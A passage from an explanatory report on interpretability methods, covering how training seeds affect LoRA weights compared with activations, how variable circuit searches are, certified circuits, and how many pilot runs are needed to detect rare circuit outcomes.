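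Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, observed this pattern in Qwen3-4B trained on solutions to mathematics problems. Two runs with the same training method but different seeds produced weight updates with a cosine similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, but their main output directions agreed at 0.99. The loss was only 0.004 higher at the midpoint between the two sets of weights, so no region of poor performance separated the two solutions.

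By contrast, two runs with the same seed but different training methods, one using all the solutions and the other only correct ones, had a similarity of 0.996. A pilot that shares the full run's starting LoRA matrices will therefore look much closer to the full run in weight space than a pilot with new ones, whatever the two runs have learned.

In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes text, sound and video, to predict the brain activity of people watching television and films. They compared how 15 runs with different seeds had changed the original model, and measured how the similarity between runs changes from the weights to the output.

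| What the comparison covers | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Activations after one layer | 0.355 |
| Activations after sixteen layers | 0.595 |
| Activations used for the prediction | 0.860 |
| Final predictions | 0.934 |

Independent noise that averages out across layers can't fully explain this rise. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of such noise to the first layer, it predicted a similarity of at least 0.82 by layer 8, but the actual similarity was at most 0.54.

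These results don't show that the runs share a circuit. Neither team searched for one, and runs trained towards the same target would be expected to agree on that task anyway. They could still differ on other tasks, as the RoBERTa and Greek results suggest. But for LoRA, nearly unrelated weight updates are not evidence that a pilot found a different mechanism, so researchers have to compare activations or causal effects instead.

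### Separating the seed from the search

The circuit search itself also adds variation. In the resampling study by Méloux and colleagues, the circuits from two searches of an unchanged model had the equivalent of a 72% overlap. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, running three searches for each combination of model and token frequency. The repeated searches found different connections, but the resulting circuits worked about equally well.

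Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with a stricter test that keeps only the selected connections. Two circuits could therefore both pass the common test even if one failed the stricter one. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most searches select.

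Small test sets cause further errors. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of estimating every candidate circuit's success rate on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any candidate passes the threshold. When the best candidate's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. A developer who compared circuit sizes in a pilot and a full run this way could find a one-head difference caused entirely by the choice of prompts.

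Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to filter out unstable components. Their method deletes examples at random, repeats the search on what remains, and counts how often it selects each component. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the search selects component $u$. The method includes $u$ if $p_u>\tau$, excludes it if $1-p_u>\tau$, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, its decisions would stay the same after any

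$$R=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

changes to the list of examples, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the guarantee covers up to five added, removed or replaced examples. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.5$ it covers none, so a guarantee against more changes requires searching smaller samples.

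In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. Anani and colleagues' third category is especially useful for comparing a pilot with a full run, because the two runs don't necessarily disagree if the method includes a head in one and leaves it undecided in the other. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new training seed or a completely new set of prompts.

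A simpler approach is to search each run twice with separate samples of prompts. Suppose two searches of the same run share 72% of their components, and searches of two different runs share 60%. If the errors in each search are independent and rarely produce the same wrong component, the runs' true overlap is about

$$\frac{0.60}{0.72}\approx 83\%.$$

The search produced more than half of the apparent 40% change in the circuit, so the uncorrected figure overstates the effect of the seed.

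### How many pilots it takes

Running several pilots can show whether outcomes vary, but it improves the forecast of a single full run only slightly. With $p=0.8$, the majority result matches the full run 74% of the time with three perfect pilots and 77% with five. Adding more independent pilots can't raise this above 80%, because the full run's outcome still depends on its own seed.

Pilots are more useful for discovering that a less common outcome is possible. The chance of seeing an outcome of frequency $q$ at least once in $n$ pilots is $1-(1-q)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

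$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-q)}.$$

For $q=0.2$, the share of unstable runs among the largest PolyPythias models, this means 14 pilots. Two pilots would show the outcome only 36% of the time, and three only 49%. Three pilots that all end in reuse are also weak evidence that replacement is rare, because they are compatible at the 95% level with replacement in up to 63% of full runs.

These numbers hold only if researchers classify every pilot correctly. If the circuit search wrongly reported replacement in 10% of runs that ended in reuse, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 such runs would be 77%. A developer should therefore repeat the search on any pilot that appears to show replacement.

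The pilots must also have the same chance of replacement as the full run. Fourteen pilots that each use 1% of the full run's compute would use only 14% of it in total, but if they all stop before replacement can begin, all 14 will show reuse.
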